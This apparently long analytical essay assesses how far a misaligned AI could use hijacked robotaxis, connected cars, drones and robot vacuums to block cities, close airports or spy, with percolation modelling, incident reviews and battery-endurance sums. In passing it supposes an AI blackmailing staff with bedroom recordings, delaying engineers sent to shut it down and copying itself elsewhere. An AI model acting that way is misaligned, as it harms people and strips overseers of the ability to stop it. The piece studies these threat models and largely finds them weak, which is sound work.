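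Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day, and the suspension lasted about four months. In July most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks. Waymo resumed service in a day. The length of a suspension doesn't show how long the roads were blocked, because a company can tow its cars away in a night and still need months to convince the authorities that they won't stop again.

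### Moscow, 1 September 2022

The false bookings on Yandex Taxi are the closest precedent for a deliberate attack, although every car had a human driver. The bookings sent enough cars to Kutuzovsky Prospekt, a main road, to jam it on a Thursday morning. The hacker collective Anonymous claimed responsibility.

Accounts disagree about how long the jam lasted. Engadget's *Anonymous claims responsibility for Moscow traffic jam tied to app exploit* reports that traffic stood still for about 40 minutes. Yandex said in a statement quoted by TaxiPoint that drivers spent about 40 minutes in jams because of the fake orders. The company also said that the congestion lasted less than an hour, according to VOI's *Moscow Traffic Concluding Hackers Call Online Taxis At The Same Time* (2022). Only The Runway, an Australian air force website, gives a figure of three hours, which it repeats from another source.

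The shorter figure, 40 minutes, is more credible because it comes from Yandex, which handled the bookings. But Yandex had a reason to play the incident down, and its figure measures the drivers' delay, which may differ from the time the street took to clear. Yandex told reporters that it had fixed the weakness, according to Newsweek, and it changed how it assigns drivers.

The drivers probably helped to end the jam, because a person who finds no passenger at the address can work out that something is wrong and leave. A robotaxi goes wherever the booking system sends it next, so a similar jam of robotaxis might last until the company had cleaned up its bookings. Even so, ordinary commands alone caused a local nuisance that a company ended within the morning.

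### How many stalled cars would break up a city

None of these incidents brought a whole city to a halt. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019), the physicists Vivek, Yanni and two colleagues used a computer simulation of Manhattan to estimate what that would take. They assumed that an intruder had disabled many connected cars at the same moment and simulated the effect on the rest of the traffic.

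Percolation, a concept from physics, can describe how stalled cars block a road. It happens when scattered pieces link up to form a chain from one side of a system to the other. On a road with several lanes, stalled cars percolate when they happen to line up closely enough across all the lanes that no other car can get through. This blocks the road as soon as the cars stop, even when there is little other traffic, whereas ordinary congestion builds up gradually as more traffic arrives.

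Vivek and colleagues first simulated a three-lane road on which cars followed each other and changed lanes according to standard traffic equations. After 100 seconds the program stopped some of the cars at random. Traffic then stopped completely in about 85% of the runs. The runs ranged from no cars stalled to all cars stalled, so this figure doesn't predict how often a real attack would stop traffic. Whether traffic stopped depended on the number of stalled cars per kilometre and hardly at all on how busy the road was.

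That allowed them to replace the simulation with a formula. Two stalled cars in neighbouring lanes form a barrier if their centres are less than 14 metres apart along the road, since a third car then has no room to weave between them. (A car in dense traffic takes up about 7 metres, and 14 is twice that.) If *s* is this distance, *L* the length of the road and *p* the chance that a given pair is too close, then

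p = (s/L) × (2 − s/L)

On a two-lane road one kilometre long, the chance *p* that two stalled cars, one in each lane, form a barrier is about 2.8%. Six stalled cars in each lane make 36 possible pairs, so the chance that at least one pair forms a barrier is 1 − 0.972³⁶, or about 64%. Vivek and colleagues give roughly 60% for this density, which is less than 5% of the density of bumper-to-bumper traffic. Wider roads are harder to block, because a barrier across three lanes needs two such pairs at once.

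They then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan. For each density of stalled cars, the program marked every street as open or blocked according to its calculated chance of being blocked, and measured how many junctions drivers could still travel between. They counted the city as broken up when the largest connected piece of the network was no longer much bigger than the next largest.

| Stalled cars per km of each lane | Result in the simulation |
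|---|---|
| About 5 | Disruptive jams generally begin |
| Up to about 10 | Small areas lose their connection, but nearly every junction still has a route to a hospital |
| About 13 | The network breaks into separate pieces |
| More than about 20 | Almost every road is blocked |
| More than about 30 | Only junctions with a hospital next to them have access to one |

The breaking point of 13 corresponds to about 10% of all the cars that could fit on Manhattan's roads, or about 30% of the cars present in moderately heavy traffic. The share is smaller at rush hour because more cars are on the road. One of the researchers said in Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) that stalling 20% of rush-hour cars would freeze traffic completely. Stalling 10% would keep emergency vehicles from getting through at a useful speed.

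The formula for a single road has good support. Vivek and colleagues tested it on US Department of Transportation records of real cars' positions, and it predicted the blockages accurately. Nobody can test the citywide result this way because nothing like it has happened. New York's accident records show no more than about 30 accidents at once.

Several assumptions probably make the threshold too high. The model treats each street as either open or shut, so traffic doesn't back up from one street into the next. It also leaves out panic and people who abandon their cars. Manhattan's grid offers many alternative routes, and Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, expects that fewer stalled cars would be enough in cities without one. But the model also omits responses that would help people get through, such as pushing dead cars to the kerb or driving ambulances over the pavement. It covers the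 moments just after the attack and doesn't show how long the city would stay split into disconnected areas.

### Robotaxis are far below the threshold

The Georgia Tech article set the attack in 2026, but actual robotaxi fleets in 2026 are much too small for it. In the simulation, Manhattan's road network stayed well connected, with more than 95% of its streets open, when fewer than about 2,500 cars stalled. Waymo has about half that many cars in the whole San Francisco area.

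San Francisco has more than 1,000 kilometres of streets. By a rough calculation, if all of Waymo's roughly 1,200 local cars were on them at once, and every street had only two lanes, there would be at most 0.6 robotaxis per kilometre of lane. The breaking point is more than twenty times higher. In the simulation's moderately heavy traffic, these cars would make up 1 to 2% of the vehicles on the road, compared with the 30% needed to reach the breaking point. Waymo plans to have five times as many cars nationally by the end of 2027. If the San Francisco fleet grew in proportion, the density would reach about 3 robotaxis per kilometre of lane, still below the level at which the simulation shows disruptive jams.

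There are enough ordinary connected cars to block a city's roads. Vivek and colleagues found that the four largest manufacturers each accounted for around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. If an intruder disabled every car from one of them at rush hour, the chance of splitting Manhattan's road network into disconnected parts would be more than 40%. With two manufacturers, it would be more than 95%. But the intruder would have to stop the cars while they were moving, which the usual anti-theft function can't do. That would take deeper access to a large share of a manufacturer's cars at once.

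Attacks too small to reach the simulation's threshold could still be dangerous. The threshold is the point at which a city's road network splits into disconnected parts, and an ambulance can lose 40 minutes long before that. In one run, 2,500 stalled cars blocked more than 70% of the roads in a single neighbourhood while the rest of Manhattan stayed connected. Vivek and colleagues also ran a separate simulation in which traffic kept moving after the attack, and it slowed at densities below the threshold. San Francisco and Wuhan fall in this range. A hijacked robotaxi fleet could probably cause serious local jams and dangerous delays today, but it couldn't split a large city's road network.

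To reduce the risk, the physicists propose dividing connected cars among separate communication networks. If a city had twenty networks with 5% of the connected cars on each, hacking any one of them would have less than a 10% chance of breaking up the street network. To cause more disruption, an intruder would have to get into several at once. Vivek would also like neighbouring cars to be on different networks, so that a single intrusion couldn't stall them side by side.

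The proposal makes most sense against an intruder with limited time and staff. A misaligned AI that could run many copies of itself, as Karnofsky imagines, might work on all twenty networks at once. Separate networks would also give little protection if the cars on them ran the same flawed software. They would still limit the damage from an accident or a single stolen password, and give defenders more chances to notice an intruder.

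### Why stopping a car is easier than crashing it

A driverless car stops when something goes wrong. In San Francisco, cars stopped because of an unanswered request, and in Wuhan, apparently because of a lost connection. Neither stoppage required a hostile command or any knowledge of how the cars drive. The designers chose this behaviour because a stationary car is usually less dangerous than one that keeps moving when something is wrong. As a result, an intruder who only manages to break something may well block a lane.

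To cause a deliberate collision, an intruder would have to keep the car driving while preventing it from braking for obstacles, and maintain that control until impact. Many of the failures that could occur before then would stop the car. Damage to the car's systems therefore makes it easier to cause a traffic jam but harder to cause a crash.

The ordinary driving software is a considerable obstacle to causing a collision. A Waymo representative told the hearing in San Francisco that the company's cars there have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers do. That figure is the company's own and covers cars working as intended, so it wouldn't apply to a car whose driving software an intruder had replaced.

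Cars with a person at the wheel have a different weakness. Vivek and colleagues mention a scenario in which a car detects an intrusion and returns control to a driver who is distracted or unprepared. False sensor readings could also cause errors in a car that does part of the driving. A resulting crash would endanger people in and near the car, but the intruder would have little control over what the car hit.

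### What one vehicle can do

Past attacks by human drivers show the range of harm from a single vehicle. In 2017, a man drove a car into a crowd in Charlottesville, Virginia, and killed one person. In 2024, an attack in Magdeburg, Germany, killed six people and another in Zhuhai, China, killed 35. In Nice in 2016, a man driving a 19-tonne lorry killed 86.

These totals can't simply be multiplied by the size of a robotaxi fleet, because they come from notorious cases and leave out attempts that killed nobody. In each case a determined person steered throughout, and the deadliest attack used a vehicle many times heavier than a taxi. Deaths per hijacked robotaxi could be far lower, and many collisions would kill nobody, since modern cars protect their occupants well.

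Even if the average collision killed few people, the total could be high. A hundred collisions that killed one person each would be deadlier than the attack in Nice. An intruder who could steer a large fleet at will could kill hundreds of people in an evening. No publicly known case comes close to that level of control. The possibility is inferred from the cars' shared software, whereas the evidence for mass stoppages comes from past events.

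### Why collisions don't hold ground

An intruder can usually use a car for only one serious collision, and would have few working cars left after using a thousand this way. Hitting another vehicle or a wall can bend a wheel, break the cooling system or set off the airbags, and many electric cars disconnect their main battery after a crash. A robotaxi is easier to disable than an ordinary car because it also needs its cameras and other sensors, several of which sit at the corners of the body, where impacts often occur. However, a low-speed bump may do little damage, and vehicles in some past attacks kept moving after hitting people.

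After a collision, the wreck blocks a lane as a stalled car would. This might delay ambulances on their way to the injured, so collisions and blocked roads together could kill more people than the collisions alone. This combination is probably the most serious harm that hijacked robotaxis could do in a short time.

Blocking roads still wouldn't give the intruder control of the area. Controlling a street means deciding who may use it, even when people resist. A soldier at a roadblock can turn one person back, let another through and call for reinforcements. A wrecked taxi only blocks things too wide to get past it. People can walk around it, and a crew can drag it away without fighting anyone. On the evening of the blackout, San Francisco's emergency workers disengaged two of the stalled Waymos and moved them by hand.

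The intruder could not easily follow up the attack. The collisions would disable many of the vehicles and give the operator a strong reason to shut down the rest. An AI whose only physical force was a taxi fleet would then have none left, and the people it had killed would not have been guarding anything it could seize.

The argument that hijacked vehicles could cause delay is somewhat stronger. For one evening in San Francisco, stalled cars kept emergency staff on the phone and the mayor became involved, although nobody had planned the stoppage and the owner still controlled the cars. A deliberate stoppage could occupy more people for longer. An AI could therefore cause a delay just by blocking roads, which requires far less control over the vehicles than causing collisions.

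## Airport closures and surveillance

Airports have stopped flights for hours after reported drone sightings, even though a small drone is too light to block a runway. Nobody has linked any of these closures to a hijacked drone, and in several cases, including the most famous, nobody has proved that there was a drone. An intruder could also use a hijacked drone, car or household robot to watch people, and could keep doing so for much longer than an airport stays closed.

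### Gatwick, 19 to 21 December 2018

Gatwick, south of London, is Britain's second-busiest airport. At 9:03 p.m. on the Wednesday before Christmas 2018, someone there reported a drone, and flights didn't resume until 5:57 a.m. on Friday, according to the BBC's *Gatwick drone attack possible inside job, say police*. That is almost 33 hours, though Thompson (2019), in *Gatwick drone inquiry has ‘no lines of inquiry’ left to pursue*, gives 30, and other reports give 36. The airport tried several times to reopen, but each time staff reported the drone again. It cancelled or delayed about 1,000 flights, disrupting some 140,000 passengers' journeys.

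Estimates of the cost of the Gatwick closure differ partly because they count different things. An airport spokesman suggested at least £20 million, according to IFSEC Insider's *Gatwick Airport spends £5m on anti-drone tech after Christmas chaos*. The Independent's *Gatwick drone disruption cost over £50m* assumed that other airlines had lost money in proportion to easyJet. It estimated losses of £35 million to £40 million for the airlines and £15 million to £30 million for the airport, for a total of £50 million to £70 million. Detrick (2019), in *Gatwick’s December Drone Closure Cost Airlines $64.5 million*, attributes the whole £50 million to the airlines. Even The Independent's lower figure for the airlines may be too high. EasyJet lost £15 million and had 82,000 of the 140,000 affected passengers, so scaling up by passengers gives about £26 million.

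The number of sightings that police considered credible also changed. Soon after the closure, they had 115 witnesses and rated 93 as credible, according to AirlineRatings' *Damaged drones ruled out of Gatwick inquiry*. By the following April, they counted 130 credible sightings by 115 people, all but six of them professionals such as police officers, pilots and air traffic controllers. When they closed the case in September 2019, they counted 129 sightings, 109 of them from credible witnesses. Police concluded that at least two drones had flown during 12 periods of 7 to 45 minutes each. In six of these periods, witnesses saw two drones at once. Police investigated and ruled out 96 people, and never found a culprit.

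There is no verified picture of the drone, although the sightings continued on and off for more than a day. The chief constable admitted that some witnesses might have seen the police's own drones. Police helicopter crews reported no drone at or near Gatwick between 19 and 31 December, according to sUAS News' *Gatwick drone disruption data delivers* (2023). A detection system the airport was testing didn't register one either. Chris Woodroofe, who led the airport's response, thought the culprit had chosen a drone the system couldn't detect, but it would also have registered nothing if there was no drone.

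Woodroofe also believed that the pilot could see the runway or was listening to the airport's communications, because the drone kept returning when the airport was about to reopen. It may have seemed to return then because staff searched the sky hardest just before letting planes take off. A small light is hard to judge at night, and people who have heard about a drone may mistake other things for one. But Woodroofe had worked with some of the witnesses for a decade and trusted them, and a helicopter crew could easily miss a small drone in the dark, so the evidence doesn't settle whether there was a drone.

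### Why the runway stayed closed

Gatwick's rules required it to close the runway if a drone was present. If there were drones, they didn't hit anything. Police identified 12 periods of possible drone activity, which add up to at most eight and a half hours. For the other three quarters or so of the closure, nobody had a drone in view, and the runway stayed shut because a drone might come back.

The average risk to passenger flights from drones is very small. UK Parliament's *Commercial and recreational drone use in the UK* cites an estimate from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, that in about two flights per million, a small drone comes close to a passenger plane moving fast enough for a collision to damage the windscreen. The chance that a drone breaks the windscreen is much smaller. But these averages include the many flights with no drone nearby. When a drone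 is reported over the runway, an airport manager needs to know the risk with a drone present, which could be far higher.

A rough calculation suggests that airports close for much smaller risks than cost alone would justify. If the Gatwick closure cost £60 million, that was about £1.8 million an hour. British government appraisals value preventing one death at around £2 million, so losing an airliner with 180 people aboard might count as a loss of £400 million, including the aircraft. On cost alone, closing for an hour would be worthwhile only if staying open carried a risk of disaster above roughly 1 in 200 during that hour. No airport would knowingly let passengers fly at anything near those odds. Calder (2023) writes in *Five years on from Gatwick drone disruption, what happened* that the aviation industry tolerates no significant risk. Woodroofe said afterwards that he would do nothing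 differently.

In *Drone Denial-of-Service Attack against Gatwick Airport*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2018) compared the closure to flooding a website with requests until nobody else can use it. He worried that such attacks cost far less than the damage they do or the defences against them. The comparison is fair on cost, but a flooded website can't serve its visitors, whereas Gatwick's runway was physically usable the whole time. Somebody has to tow away a stalled car before traffic can use the lane, but an airport can reopen as soon as its managers accept the risk.

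This makes airport closures a weak way for a misaligned AI to gain time. They can strand many passengers, but a government that badly needed to get engineers to a data centre could decide to fly them despite the risk. Some drones also have geofencing, software that keeps them out of mapped areas such as airports, so an intruder who could only give ordinary commands might not get them near a runway.

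### The closures of 2025 and 2026

Copenhagen Airport stopped flights on the evening of 22 September 2025, a few days before a European Union summit in the city. Police at first said that a skilled pilot had flown two or three large drones over the airport, according to AP's *Danish police investigate after drones flew over Copenhagen Airport for hours* (2025). Nine months later they closed the case without naming a suspect. Reuters' *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026) reported that they could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been there.

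The alarm had spread well beyond the airport. Danish police received more than 7,000 reports over several days and confirmed none of them, according to ABC Color's *La Policía no halla pruebas de que drones provocaran cierre del aeropuerto* (2026). They admitted they had lacked suitable equipment, and have since bought detectors and trained officers to use them. The lead investigator also said the police should have been clearer about their doubts. The remaining evidence at Copenhagen consists of witness statements and a few isolated, unexplained radar echoes, according to Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* (2026). Some of the other Danish sightings were probably real, because the armed forces concluded from technical data and soldiers' observations that drones had flown over military sites that month.

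The airport in Aalborg, in northern Denmark, closed two days after Copenhagen's (Camino Gonzalez, 2025, *Denmark*). It closed again in November, but the authorities found no drone (Gamereactor, *Denmark's Aalborg Airport temporarily closes over suspected drone threat*). Norwegian police dropped their investigation of a September airport closure in Oslo because they lacked evidence of drones (UA.News, *Flights were suspended at a German airport due to an unidentified drone*).

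The clearest confirmation came from Leipzig/Halle, a German cargo and passenger airport, in August 2026. Air traffic stopped during the night, and the authorities later found an object on the runway (Ion, 2026, *Zboruri suspendate pe un aeroport din Germania, după apariția unei drone*). The Kyiv Independent's *Suspected drone activity halts flights at Luxembourg airport* (2026) reported that the drones carried explosives, apparently meant for a Ukrainian cargo plane, and that the German government blamed a Russian intelligence service. Civilian camera drones carry no explosives, so the case is weak evidence of what an intruder could do by hijacking them.

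The evidence from later closures is thinner. Luxembourg's airport said it had detected drones, according to Meduza's *Luxembourg’s only airport halted flights for hours after ‘unauthorized drones’ were detected* (2026). The closure affected more than 1,800 passengers and diverted 17 incoming flights, according to The Brussels Times' *Luxembourg airport suspends flights due to drone activity, including to Brussels*. The prime minister said it was too early to tell where the drones had come from. In Genoa, control tower staff spotted two drones, which later vanished from radar, according to Report's *Unidentified drones prompt closure of Genoa airport* (2026). At Cologne/Bonn, the authorities gave no details of the drone that halted flights or of its pilot. Fakti.bg's *Drone halts flights at Cologne/Bonn Airport for 2.5 hours* (2026) counts 15 drone incidents there in 2025 and five in the first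 half of 2026. Berlin's airport had eight drone sightings in 2025 and 28 in the first half of 2026, according to Fakti.bg's *Drone temporarily halts Berlin-Brandenburg Airport* (2026).

| Airport | Date | Length of closure | Evidence of a drone | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 22–23 September 2025 | 4 hours | Police could neither confirm it nor rule it out | AP, Reuters |
| Aalborg | 16 November 2025 | about 1 hour | Police found none | Gamereactor |
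| Berlin | November 2025 | nearly 2 hours | Reported, no details given | Fakti.bg |
| Leipzig/Halle | August 2026 | overnight, hours not given | Confirmed, with explosives | Ion, The Kyiv Independent |
| Berlin | September 2026 | about 45 minutes | Several people reported one | Fakti.bg |
| Luxembourg | 18–19 September 2026 | several hours | Detected, according to the airport | Meduza |
| Genoa | 19 November 2026 | 4 hours | Tower staff reported two | Report |
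| Cologne/Bonn | 27–28 November 2026 | about 2.5 hours | Not confirmed | Fakti.bg |

None of these closures came close to Gatwick's 33 hours, except perhaps Leipzig's, whose exact length is unclear. One reason may be that airports now have ways to decide when the danger has passed. At Jersey in October 2026, planes could land again after 30 minutes without a new sighting, according to Fakti.bg's *Drones disrupt flights at Jersey airport* (2026). A mistaken sighting also restarts that wait. In Munich, police sent up a helicopter after two pilots reported a possible drone. The crew found nothing suspicious, and the airport reopened after about an hour, according to the Slovenian report *Na letališču v Münchnu zaradi domnevnega drona začasno ustavili promet*. European airports don't seem to share a single rule for reopening.

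### Would repeated alarms wear down the caution?

To keep an airport closed, an AI would need the airport's managers to keep taking each alarm seriously. Some evidence suggests that airports reopen faster with practice. A few weeks after the Gatwick closure, a drone sighting at Heathrow stopped flights for only an hour. A suspected drone at Gatwick in May 2023 disrupted flights for just under an hour and caused 12 diversions. Berlin's closure in September 2026 was less than half as long as its closure the year before. By contrast, Genoa's closure, which local media described as the first of its kind in Italy, lasted four hours.

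Cologne/Bonn doesn't fit this pattern, because it had plenty of practice and still took two and a half hours. Alarms can also lead to more alarms. An aviation group called the Flight Safety Board told the British MPs that media coverage had led airline pilots to expect drones, and that they were "operating on a hair-trigger". Model aircraft enthusiasts repeatedly flew a popular drone up to 400 feet and back down until its battery ran out. They used the result to calculate its maximum height, and concluded that pilots who reported multi-rotor drones above 6,000 feet must have been mistaken. Both groups had an interest in playing down the danger, but Denmark's 7,000 unconfirmed reports suggest that they were at least partly right. The rise in sightings at Berlin could mean that more drones are flying there, or that more people are looking for them.

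Repeated alarms would therefore probably lead airport managers to shorten closures before they led them to hesitate over closing at all. A manager who ignores ten false alarms saves some money, but could be responsible for many deaths if the eleventh is real, and after Leipzig it would be hard to argue that the danger is imaginary. Better detectors can shorten a closure without requiring the manager to take more risk, because they provide evidence that the sky is clear. Gatwick spent £5 million on detection and counter-drone equipment within days of the 2018 closure, and it flew its own drone every day to check that the equipment could detect it.

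### What small drones can carry and damage

Most camera drones weigh about a kilogram or less and can lift little besides their own camera. The delivery drones that companies such as Wing and Zipline fly carry roughly one to four kilograms. The Chinese manufacturer DJI sells a cargo drone that can lift 30 kilograms, and farm drones that spray tens of litres of liquid. But a hijacked drone can carry only what somebody has already attached to it. Special Sergeant Kevin Taylor told the MPs about six people who flew six drones at once to deliver drugs to a prison, with one person on the ground for each drone.

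Without a load, a drone can hurt people by falling on them. The energy of a falling object, ignoring air resistance, is

E = m × g × h

where *m* is its mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and *h* the height of the fall. A 0.9-kilogram drone that falls 30 metres reaches about 265 joules. One category of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2021 rules for flying over people requires that a drone cause no worse injury than a rigid object that transfers about 15 joules. A solid 0.9-kilogram weight would have that much energy after falling 1.7 metres. A drone is less dangerous than the same weight of metal because it bends and breaks on impact, so less of the energy goes into the person it hits. It could still injure someone badly, and might occasionally kill. By comparison, a two-tonne car at 50 kilometres per hour has about 190,000 joules, some 700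 times as much as the falling drone.

A drone that hits an aircraft could do more harm, but experts disagree about how much. The CAA told the MPs that a small drone was unlikely to do significant damage to a modern jet engine, and that a plane with several engines could probably land safely even if it did. Captain Tim Pottage of the British Airline Pilots' Association objected that nobody had tested a drone against a large airliner engine. He feared that a broken blade would burst out through the casing. The MPs knew of no independent tests that supported him, but they were concerned that there was no agreement on the consequences.

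Official studies give some support to the pilots' concern. In 2016, British officials and the pilots' association found through laboratory and computer tests that a collision with a drone could significantly damage an airliner or a helicopter in some circumstances. A group of universities working for the Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2017 that drones did more structural damage than birds of the same weight at the same speed, because their motors, batteries and cameras are hard. Helicopters are at greater risk than airliners because they fly lower, their rotors are vulnerable, and small ones have weaker windscreens. The MPs recommended temporary no-drone zones around the places where helicopters land.

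In January 2025, a man flying a small camera drone to look at wildfire damage in Los Angeles lost sight of the drone, and it hit a firefighting plane. According to US prosecutors, the collision made a hole in the plane's wing. The plane landed safely, and the main harm was that it was out of service for several days while the fires were still burning.

### Watching through other people's machines

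Drones can also be used for surveillance, which the victims may never know about, but they are not ideal for it. The Royal Academy of Engineering thought drones were unlikely to threaten privacy more than phone cameras do. Witnesses told the MPs in 2019 that people would hear a drone's rotors, and that its lens was too weak to make out a face from 50 feet up. Manufacturers have since put telephoto lenses on ordinary camera drones, so the point about lenses is out of date, but the rotors are still loud.

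A parked car or a robot vacuum attracts less attention because people expect it to be there. Some of the largest known exposures of data from such machines resulted from companies' mistakes. Toyota disclosed in 2023 that a misconfigured cloud system had exposed location data from about 2.15 million customers' cars in Japan for nearly ten years. Some video from outward-facing cameras had been exposed for more than six years. The company said it had found no sign of misuse, and the location data didn't include the owners' names. In 2024, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that Volkswagen's software company had left data from about 800,000 electric cars accessible for months, including precise locations for more than half of them.

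Robot vacuums can expose the inside of a home. In 2024, Australia's ABC News reported that intruders had taken over several Ecovacs vacuums in American cities within a few days. One intruder shouted racist abuse through a vacuum's speaker at a family in Minnesota. The father said it would have been worse if the intruder had watched them silently. In February 2026, The Verge reported on a man who found he could see and hear through about 7,000 DJI robot vacuums around the world and view floor plans of the homes. DJI fixed the weakness soon after learning of it.

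The Minnesota family discovered the intrusion because the intruder made a noise. An intruder who only watches gives the owner little reason to act, since the robot still cleans and the car still starts. The owner keeps the machine running by charging it, emptying it and having it repaired, which also keeps it usable for the intruder. An airport or a robotaxi company, by contrast, begins to respond within minutes of a visible disruption. This difference is probably why Toyota's data could stay exposed for years while most airport closures ended within hours. Quiet access can still end if a security researcher finds the weakness or a routine update happens to close it.

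An intruder could still learn something useful. An AI could discover from an engineer's car that staff were gathering at a data centre in the middle of the night, and guess that they meant to shut it down. Knowing this would help the AI only if it could act on it, for example through someone it was paying, or by moving itself to other computers before they finished.

Of the ways to use information, blackmail comes closest to force. An AI that needs human helpers could use a recording from someone's bedroom to frighten that person into obeying. But blackmail reveals the surveillance to the victim, who could go to the police or the manufacturer and start an investigation that ends the AI's access to every machine of that model. An AI might accept that risk to coerce one employee who has the right password. Coercing thousands of people would be much harder, because any one of them could report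 it.

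## How long the machines run without human help

The owner of a hijacked robotaxi would stop looking after it once it blocked streets or hit people, whereas the unsuspecting owner of a hijacked robot vacuum would keep doing so. The robotaxi would then have only the energy on board, which could run its computers for a day or two if it stood still. A small drone, also limited to the energy on board, could stay in the air for about half an hour.

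### Working out endurance

If nobody recharges or refuels a machine, its endurance is

T = E / P

where *T* is the time in hours, *E* the usable stored energy in kilowatt-hours and *P* the average power draw in kilowatts. A machine that has 10 kilowatt-hours left and draws 2 kilowatts will run for five hours.

For a robotaxi, *E* is the easier figure to find. Waymo's most familiar car, the electric Jaguar I-PACE, has a 90-kilowatt-hour battery and a claimed range of 240 miles (about 390 kilometres), according to Digital Trends. Carmakers keep part of a battery in reserve, and batteries lose capacity with age, so 80 usable kilowatt-hours is a reasonable assumption.

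The power draw is less certain. A stationary robotaxi keeps its computers and sensors running so that it can set off again. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a figure for this. *From Smarter to Hungrier* (2026), a paper on energy use in cars that rely heavily on software, estimates 800 to 1,000 watts for the computing behind robotaxi features. *Automation is no barrier to light vehicle electrification* (2019) assumes 1,000 watts for computers and 150 for sensors, and notes that other estimates run from a few hundred watts to several thousand. *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2020) puts a complete system at more than 1,000 watts, or almost 2,000 with a backup. An analyst told InsideEVs that the robotaxis of General Motors' former subsidiary Cruise used 1,500 to 3,000 watts.

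| Estimate | Power draw | Time standing still on 80 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| *From Smarter to Hungrier*, computers only | 0.8–1 kW | 80–100 hours |
| *Automation is no barrier to light vehicle electrification* | 1.15 kW | about 70 hours |
| *Computing Systems for Autonomous Driving*, with a duplicate | almost 2 kW | about 40 hours |
| InsideEVs, Cruise's cars | 1.5–3 kW | 27–53 hours |

The figure of 2 kilowatts seems a sensible one for Waymo. CleanTechnica's *A look under our trunk* (2026), which reproduces a text by the company, describes two computing units that normally both run at full workload, so that either can take over if the other fails. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the true figure may be lower. On a hot or cold day, climate control would add to it. At 2 kilowatts, the sum for a fully charged robotaxi standing still is

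T = 80 / 2 = 40 hours

A car with its driving computers switched off uses far less power and could keep most of its charge for weeks, but it can't detect the road until the computers restart.

Driving shortens this considerably. *From Smarter to Hungrier* gives 15 to 20 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres as typical for an electric car, and the Jaguar's claimed range implies a figure close to the upper end. Assume 20, and assume an average speed in city traffic of 20 kilometres per hour, including stops. Moving the car then takes 4 kilowatts, and the driving system's 2 kilowatts bring the total to 6:

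T = 80 / 6 ≈ 13 hours

The car would cover about 270 kilometres in that time, and a third of its energy would go to computers and sensors. The share was higher for Cruise, whose cars had smaller batteries. InsideEVs calculates that a Cruise car's self-driving system, drawing 2 kilowatts, would have used two thirds of the car's original battery capacity during a 20-hour shift.

A camera drone has much less energy and can't rest in the air. DJI's Mavic 3, which weighs about 0.9 kilograms, has a battery of 77 watt-hours, and the company says it can hover for up to 40 minutes without wind. Those two figures imply an average draw of about 115 watts. Assume that the drone lands with a fifth of its charge left, as a careful pilot would make sure it did, and the usable energy is about 62 watt-hours:

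T = 0.062 / 0.115 ≈ 0.54 hours, or 32 minutes

The drone draws far less power than a standing robotaxi, but its battery holds only about a thousandth as much energy. Most of its power goes into pushing air down to stay up. Wind and extra weight shorten the flight, and cold reduces what the battery can deliver.

Small wheeled robots fall between cars and drones in how long they can run. *Power-Efficient Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) reports that one drew 30 to 90 watts in total, depending on what it was doing. With an assumed battery of 300 watt-hours, it would run for three to ten hours. The motors used between 17% and 55% of the power, so a robot that stopped moving but kept its sensors and computer on would cut its power use by at most 55%. *Estimating Achievable Range of Ground Robots Operating on Single Battery Discharge* (2018) notes that many estimates of a robot's range ignore the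 capacity a battery loses with age.

Running on petrol wouldn't greatly change how long road vehicles last without human help. Before the Jaguar, Waymo used hybrid minivans, which have a petrol engine as well as a battery. Suppose an ordinary petrol car has a 50-litre tank and burns 1 litre an hour while idling and 2 litres an hour in slow city traffic. It would idle for about 50 hours or drive for 25. Generating 2 kilowatts for a self-driving system might burn roughly another litre an hour, cutting those times to about 25 and 17 hours. These are round assumptions, and real engines vary a good deal. A litre of petrol holds about 9 kilowatt-hours, so the full tank stores more than five times as much energy as the Jaguar's battery, but the engine loses most of it as heat. The tank can be refilled in minutes at a filling station, but a person usually has to operate the pump.

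### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

Some Waymo cars ran out of charge in traffic on the night of 4 July 2026. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people had gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, and that the roads around the event were jammed. Waymo blamed the crowds, congestion and unplanned road closures.

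Reports differ on how many Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco on July 4. Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*, puts the number at around a dozen. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) says dozens and quotes a witness who saw about 20. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* reports more than 30 in the event's only parking area, where they blocked spaces for hours. The counts may cover different places and kinds of trouble. According to SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026), Waymo confirmed that tow trucks removed some cars that had run out of battery, but it hasn't said how many.

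The robotaxis that ran out of power had probably entered the jam with little charge left after a day's work, unless their software shuts them down while the battery still holds a useful amount. Small, citing the New York Times, says that some people were stuck behind the cars for over three hours. A robotaxi drawing 2 kilowatts would use 6 kilowatt-hours in three hours, or less than 8% of a full battery. Even at twice that draw, with the air conditioning on and the car occasionally creeping forward, it would use only 15%.

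A hijacker would take over the fleet's cars at whatever charge they had. The forty-hour figure applies to a car fresh from the charger, and one near the end of its shift might have only an hour or two left.

The empty batteries caused at most part of the jam. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that died in the road and led to hours of gridlock, whereas Waymo says the gridlock drained the cars. Both can be true, since a car whose battery runs out in a jam makes the jam worse. Uber told city supervisors that two thirds of its drivers in the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge, were moving at 10 miles per hour or less by 9 p.m. Uber competes with Waymo and blamed it for blocking key roads, so its account needs some caution. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, called the stalled Waymos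 only one part of a "stew of bad things".

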